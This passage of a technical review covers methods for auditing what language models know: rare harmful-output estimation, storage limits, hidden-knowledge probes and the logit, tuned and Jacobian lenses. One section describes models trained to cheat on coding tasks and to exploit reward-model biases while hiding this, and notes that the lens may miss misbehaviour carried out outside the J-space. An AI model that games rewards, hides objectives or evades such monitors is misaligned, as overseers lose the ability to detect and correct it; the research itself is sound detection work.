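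The bound also applies only to the distribution of prompts that the auditor sampled. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a harmful request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Ten thousand refusals of one wording therefore don't guarantee that the model will refuse another. And a model that has learned to refuse may still know the answer, even if it very rarely gives it.

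A single answer is especially weak evidence. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers, and it may have flagged some harmless ones by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if all the answers were harmless. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers.

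### Forecasting and estimating rare outputs

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities with far fewer queries than a model receives once it is public. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to predict behaviour at the larger scale. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a particular behaviour. In a large set of queries, much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities, so they forecast the maximum probability in such a set.

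They converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten queries with the highest scores. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Extending this line gives the score that one query in 90,000 should exceed, even if the test contained only 900 queries.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and compared their forecasts with the real maximum. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from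 the model's token probabilities without sampling, but this leaves out the same information in other words. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt.

Wu and Hilton studied a more basic version of the problem in transformers with one, two or four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token, given random inputs of a certain kind. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how likely each token was, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

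One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is ten times as likely under the altered distribution counts for a tenth as much. Importance sampling works only if it finds some input that triggers the output. Another approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find one. Its most successful form records the activations just before the unembedding and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the output. This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

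Importance sampling gave the better estimates in that study. However, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same models without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Their method also works on activations, but breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps that each succeed one time in ten make a one-in-a-million event. The method's estimates were less biased, but the errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophic risks might still prefer a method that errs on the high side.

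Other work from 2026 estimates the probability of whole answers, including from larger models. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), describes a method that samples only from the original model. It periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for answers orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling can detect. All of these methods require someone to specify what counts as a hit, so they can't alert an auditor to dangerous knowledge that nobody thought to look for.

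### A limit from storage capacity

Even without sampling, a model's size gives a rough limit on how long a full inventory of its facts could be. *Physics of Language Models* reports a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit per parameter for facts that appeared 100 times. When the training text also contained seven times as much junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20.

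Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. The researchers calculated how many bits they would need to encode the strings using the trained model's predictions, then subtracted that from the strings' total information to find how much the model had stored. As they added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

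Those models had at most 20 million parameters, and the result depends on the setup. In a similar test with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter. The paper describes its measurements as amounts the models achieved, not upper limits.

The length of the inventory also depends on how many bits each fact takes. Choosing one of *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits. In the invented biographies used in *Physics of Language Models*, a person's university subject was one of 100 and took 6.6 bits, while a birth date was one of 67,200 and took 16 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits.

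At 2 bits per parameter and 10 bits per fact, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 1.4 billion facts, about 14 times the number of triples in the first GPTKB. Reading that many facts at one per second without a break would take 44 years. The estimate falls to about 340 million facts at 0.78 bits per parameter and 16 bits per fact, and rises to 3.6 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter and 7 bits per fact.

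A real model probably stores fewer facts, because it also needs capacity for grammar and skills, and these sums ignore the space needed to store the names the facts are about. But a model can also state many facts that it infers from others, and those take no extra space. A list of everything it could correctly say might therefore be longer than a list of what it has stored.

Size predicts how many obscure facts a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that, across 93 models with public weights, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use. But a dangerous procedure of 100 facts, at 10 bits each, would take up less than a ten-millionth of the 7-billion-parameter model's capacity, so even a small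 model has room for it.

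## Facts a model can recognise but does not say

Language models can recognise correct answers that they do not produce, much as people often recognise a name they could not recall. Repeated sampling cannot measure this gap, because it counts only the answers a model eventually produces. *Inside-Out* instead gives the model correct and incorrect candidate answers to each question and tests whether a score computed from the model ranks the correct ones above the incorrect ones.

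### Knowledge as a ranking

For each question *q*, the researchers pair every correct answer *a* with every plausible incorrect answer *b*. There can be several correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If *S* is the score and *N* is the number of pairs, then

*K* = (number of pairs in which *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / *N*

A tie counts as a failure. The stricter measure *K*\* is 1 if *K* = 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single incorrect answer that scores at least as high as a correct one makes it 0. The full definition averages *K* over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording per question.

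The value of *K* depends on the score. Three of the four scores in the study are external, meaning that they use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens:

- **Answer probability** multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- **Per-token probability** takes their geometric mean, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- **Verdict** comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks it to reply A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A.

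The fourth score is internal. After the model processes the question and answer, a linear probe uses the model's activations to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external score.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave these scores:

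| Answer | Answer probability | Per-token probability | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

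Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every incorrect answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it gets three pairs right. The verdict ranks "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and level with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two. Only the probe gets all eight pairs right, though it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, which makes the example weaker than it looks, because a score that simply favoured such answers would get all eight pairs right too.

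### The hidden-knowledge experiment

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these types of question because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. They drew 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1, and another language model marked each one correct or incorrect. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

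The probe gave a higher average *K* than the best external score for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the difference between, say, 0.5 and 0.7. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

In 7.2% of questions, the model seemed to know an answer that it almost never gave. For each of these questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one. An auditor who relied on the samples would have concluded that the model did not know these facts. The Volvo question is not in this group, because the model sometimes said "Volvo", although it never said "Volvo Buses".

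### What the probe may have learned

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading what the model has stored. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label.

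A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe learned random labels almost as well as real parts of speech, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural comparison, since the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation.

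*Inside-Out* trains a linear probe on one set of facts and tests it on another. For example, if the probe learned who someone's spouse was during training, the researchers made sure that person was not the answer to any test question. The probe therefore could not have learned the test answers from its own training.

The probe might still detect something other than knowledge, such as how uncertain the model is. A model that is unsure about a question will often get it wrong, so a probe could predict errors without information about the right answer. The researchers guarded against this by training the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer. Uncertainty about a question is the same for both answers, so it doesn't help the probe tell them apart. It doesn't raise *K* either, because *K* compares only answers to the same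 question.

This training also makes the 7.2% harder to dismiss. In each training pair, the correct answer was the model's greedy-decoding answer, and the incorrect one was sampled at a high temperature. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked an answer the model never gave near the bottom.

Plausibility is harder to rule out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied probes that judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random correct item scores above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC resembles *K* but pools all the questions. The probe reached 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them, because many false conclusions sounded wrong by themselves. On factual questions, a probe might similarly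 prefer a French name for a French novelist's husband, which would reflect some knowledge but not knowledge of whom she married.

A probe may also reflect the model's opinion of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where they conflict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged their own answers. Lu found the direction in the activations that separated correct from incorrect answers in one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, this direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected.

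Following the model's opinion would be less of a problem for a list of what the model has stored, true or false, than for a list of true facts. The model's reported opinion also cannot fully explain the *Inside-Out* result, because the probe ranked answers better than the model's own verdicts did. Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are.

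Separate evidence suggests that models hold some information about their factual answers that other models lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the other model's activations often worked about as well, largely because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations worked about 5% better for factual questions and no better for maths.

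### How much requires access to internals

Asking a model to check an answer can reveal some of the knowledge that it doesn't state on its own. The verdict score, which is based on this check, was the best external score for every model and relation in *Inside-Out*. In the Volvo example, it raised *K* from 0.375 to 0.625. It worked especially well for Llama, which is why that model's gap was only 14%. An auditor could compute this score through any interface that shows token probabilities.

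Villuri and colleagues argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge 1,200 conclusions, half of them false, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe separated true from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without a probe. The gap was generally smaller for false conclusions, though "yes" always scored higher. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUC exceeded that of the output scores by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters.

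However, a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores. The probe also beat that paper's verdict score, which is nearly the same measurement as the yes–no difference. Logic puzzles may differ from obscure facts, since the model works out a puzzle's answer from the text it is given but has to retrieve an obscure fact from its weights.

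The 40% gap is relative to only the three external scores that the researchers tried. Their definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, and nobody can test them all. They also did not tune the wording of their prompts, so a better prompt might recover more.

### Stored but not recalled

Prompting can recover a lot of knowledge from larger models. Outsiders cannot run probes on GPT-5 because OpenAI has not released its weights, but Calderon and colleagues' method of comparing stored and recalled facts needs only prompts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were never stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Failures to recall stored facts became more common as the models grew, because the larger models had stored more facts.

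Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

Models could also recognise answers to reversed questions that they failed to produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction but only 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than the originals, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had evidently stored the link in a form that worked in both directions.

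Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of those they had apparently not stored, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find stored facts rather than work out new ones. Calderon and colleagues propose that the right context may often bring out knowledge that looks hidden.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, using questions about the same four relations as *Inside-Out* and a second set of factual questions. They measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct, first with reasoning turned on and then with it turned off. Reasoning raised this rate for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it, even though most of the questions needed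 only a single fact and so required little reasoning.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The model often listed related facts before answering, and when the researchers gave it only those facts, with reasoning off and any statement of the answer removed, it recovered most of the gain. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

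These results weaken any conclusion drawn from sampling a model with reasoning turned off, because the 3/*n* bound holds only for the setting the auditor sampled. They don't show that reasoning would recover the particular facts the probe found in *Inside-Out*, since Gekhman and colleagues tested different models in these experiments and trained no probes.

### Someone has to supply the answer

A probe of this kind scores a question together with a proposed answer. It can test whether a model ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", but it cannot generate either name, so it cannot list what the model knows.

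One could have the model generate candidate answers and use the probe to choose among them. In *Inside-Out*, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised the figure to 32.0%, so there were many right answers that the probe could not select only because the model had not generated them. But even then, the probe ranked a wrong answer first for 68% of questions, so a list of its top-ranked answers would consist mostly of false positives.

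Trying every possible answer would make this worse. Suppose a question has one correct answer and a million incorrect ones, and a probe achieves a *K* of 0.999. A thousand incorrect answers would still score above the correct one. For a question about someone's spouse, with some 8 billion people as candidates, about 8 million incorrect answers would. Accepting only answers above a fixed score doesn't solve the problem, since a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers to the Volvo question.

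A smaller hint often lets the model finish the answer itself. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters only the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. In all but the three weakest models, the share was 40–50% regardless of model size.

A first token also gives away information. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start with an incorrect one of the same type, such as "L" for London, to which the model had given about the same probability. In four models, they looked at questions where the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. The models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect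 one in 60–67% of cases, against 50% expected by chance, which is real but weak evidence of recognition.

Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting with a different character each time, and keep the answer it scored highest. At least one answer was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the search helped little because the model usually scored its original wrong start higher than a correct one.

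Someone also has to supply the question, so this method has the same availability bias as fixed tests. An auditor who already knows the correct temperature for a step in a dangerous synthesis could check whether a model ranks it above incorrect ones, but this would not reveal a step the auditor had never heard of.

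## Reading activations as words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens takes an activation from partway through the model and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, so nobody has to supply candidate answers. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe the activation in words. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all end by applying the model's own unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the activation first.

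### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the activation as it is. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer *l*:

logit lens = softmax(*U* · LN(*h*(*l*)))

Lv and colleagues followed the capital of France through GPT-2 small in this way. A logit is a token's score before the softmax.

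*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that if each layer makes a small update to a running prediction of the next token, an early reading from the lens should look like a draft of the final one. The lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating those layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. This is reasonable near the end of the network, where few additions remain, but less so near the beginning.

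A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, with Paris = (1, 0) and Rome = (0, 1) in the unembedding. After some middle layer, the activation is *h* = (1, 2). Leaving out normalisation, each token's score is its dot product with *h*:

Paris: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1

Rome: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2

The logit lens ranks Rome first. But if the later layers swap the two coordinates, the final vector is (2, 1) and the model outputs Paris. The activation already encoded Paris, but in a different coordinate system from the one the unembedding uses.

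Real models differ in how much this matters. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on other open models (GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M). On GPT-Neo, the lens's output was biased towards some tokens until the very end of the network.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed correcting the coordinates with a separate map for each layer, which consists of a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

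tuned lens = softmax(*U* · LN(*A*(*l*) · *h*(*l*) + *b*(*l*)))

Researchers fit *A* and *b* by running ordinary text through the model and adjusting both until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The model's weights stay fixed. In the example, training could set *A* to swap the coordinates, and the lens would then rank Paris first.

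The tuned lens's drawback is that it is trained only to predict the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares lenses on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. One prompt led Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the answer "red" through an unnamed intermediate step, Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" appeared only in some layers and lower in the ranking, displaced by the coming answer.

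This can happen because activations that combine Mars with a question about colour usually precede "red". The matrix *A* can learn that association, so the lens can produce "red" from a layer where the model has not yet worked it out. The vector *b* can also supply common answers regardless of the input. In the two-coordinate example, a lens that left *h* unchanged and added *b* = (2, 0) would get (3, 2) and rank Paris first without learning anything about the swap. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came almost entirely from *b*.

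*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the tuned lens's early answers as a sign that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. These early readings show that an observer could predict the model's answer from those layers, but not that the model has already computed it. The tuned lens also hides intermediate concepts that the model never outputs, which is a disadvantage when listing what the model knows.

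### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures how an activation affects the output instead of learning to predict it. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the change in coordinate *i* of the final vector per unit of a tiny change in coordinate *j* of the activation. In the two-coordinate example, raising the first coordinate of *h* raises only the second coordinate of the final vector, and vice versa:

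*J* = [0 1; 1 0], so *J* · *h* = (2, 1)

The Jacobian lens therefore ranks Paris first.

A real network is not linear, so its Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. They also averaged over every position *t* in the text and every position *t*′ at or after it:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Jacobian lens = softmax(*U* · LN(*J*(*l*) · *h*(*l*)))

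Setting *J* to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average in *J* includes later positions, a word can rank highly even if the model is unlikely to say it next. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context, so the top tokens are words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The method assumes that one fixed matrix per layer can approximate all later processing.

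Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how the Jacobian lens differs from the tuned lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned. The tuned lens is a fitted map, so it captures whatever tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that later layers will draw from it. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of an extremely small increase in the concept, too small to set off those further steps. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the two approaches mathematically by connecting the average Jacobian to the best linear readout, and attributes their differences to nonlinear processing and to activations that don't follow a normal distribution.

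Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the concepts in two sets. The Jacobian lens beat the others even when the researchers computed it by averaging over only 10 text samples.

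### What appears in the lens

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives readable word lists from about layer 38 to layer 92, with layers numbered as percentages of the model's depth. Earlier lists are mostly noise, and later ones show the next token. The early noise could mean that nothing in those layers corresponds to words, or that the lens can't read what does.

One experiment provides evidence on this without using the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation also shifted gradually. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So something in the model does change at that depth, although a better lens might still find words in earlier layers.

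The lens gives every token its own direction in the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of that direction with the activation (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). Because there are more tokens than coordinates, some mixture of directions can reproduce almost any activation, so finding one reveals little by itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

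They added directions one at a time and chose 25 because, in the readable layers, after about that many, another direction typically improved the match no more than a random one would. These directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the residual stream carries is outside the J-space.

The number of separate ideas is smaller still. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 at any one comma, counting all the readable layers together. A single layer had only one or two.

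### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two tokens, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they swapped the amounts for "spider" and "ant", it answered 6.

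Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", in which case the researchers would have been swapping answers without realising it.

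The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

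A single swap of France for China can change a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across four kinds of concept, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, success ranged from 42 of 48 trials with countries to none of 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match the number tokens.

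### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents describing the cheats and then through reinforcement learning. Gurnee's team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, started each reply with "I", and looked at the lens's list for that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared often, even for a request to write a credit-card number checker, but were essentially absent in a comparison model. The words were already common after training on the documents alone. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result, because he suspects that this kind of broad misalignment is easy to detect.

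The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model, or when the logit lens was applied to the misbehaving one. Nanda finds this result much more impressive, since many researchers had taken a while to uncover the hidden objective. He also warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which real models may not do.

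When the researchers counted these words, they already knew what both models had learned. An auditor without that knowledge would have found "reward" and "bias" in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Those two words would be a good reason to investigate further, but the auditor couldn't tell from them that the model puts chocolate in banana bread, or why.

### What the lens leaves out

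A concept appears under its own name only if that name is a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to connect. This seriously limits an audit of chemical knowledge, because the names of obscure compounds usually take several tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to handle longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, another model wrote passages that stopped just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at that point and adjusted them to emphasize what distinguished the word from the others. The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and did about as well with four-token words as with single tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in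 advance. Another extension is more like an activation verbalizer, because it trains a model to propose whole phrases.

The list also doesn't show how its words are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell whether they belong to a fact, a supposition or a denial. A lens lists concepts rather than facts or skills.

Some other knowledge doesn't appear in the lens's list of words, even while the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the length, but the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions.

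The same may be true of some factual knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed, but scores on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options, fell well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. The model could apparently still recognise many correct answers without the concepts at the top of the lens's list, so an auditor can't conclude from a word's absence there that the model lacks the knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, partly because a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without using the J-space.

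### Results on other models

All the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's own models. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 text samples. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspellings, and found that swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model reported having in mind. The early, middle and late layers were less cleanly divided than in Sonnet 4.5.

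The rhyming and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. For two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer worked better. Swapping the intermediate concept may therefore have worked only because Qwen's directions for France and Paris are so closely related that changing one also changes the other. The comparison of layers had ruled out this explanation for Claude. The replication is thus stronger evidence that the lens can read concepts than that two-step reasoning passes through them.

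The spider example also works on a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tests Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, chosen because the answer was known.

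An amateur researcher got the opposite result on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. Averaging over 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference. However, the Jacobian lens is not meant for predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of the three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5, though it was the best at finding unspoken concepts.

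In the GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions further on. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens's average includes later positions. Part of the problem may be that a few directions dominate its matrix, *J*. In a separate test on GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to *J*, which blends in the logit lens, improved the Jacobian lens's next-token predictions at every layer and made them slightly better than the logit lens's at layer 12. Neither test measured whether the Jacobian lens could find unspoken concepts, and GPT-2 may be too small to do much reasoning with them. But the tests do show that anyone using the lens on a new model has to check first that it works there.

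### Words that do not belong on the list

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any activation, so it always produces a top 25, even if the activation contains nothing that corresponds to a word. This is a problem in the early layers, where the lists look like those from any other layer but common tokens can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the input. In the GPT-2 test, one altered version of the Jacobian lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it had ranked only nine different tokens first across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

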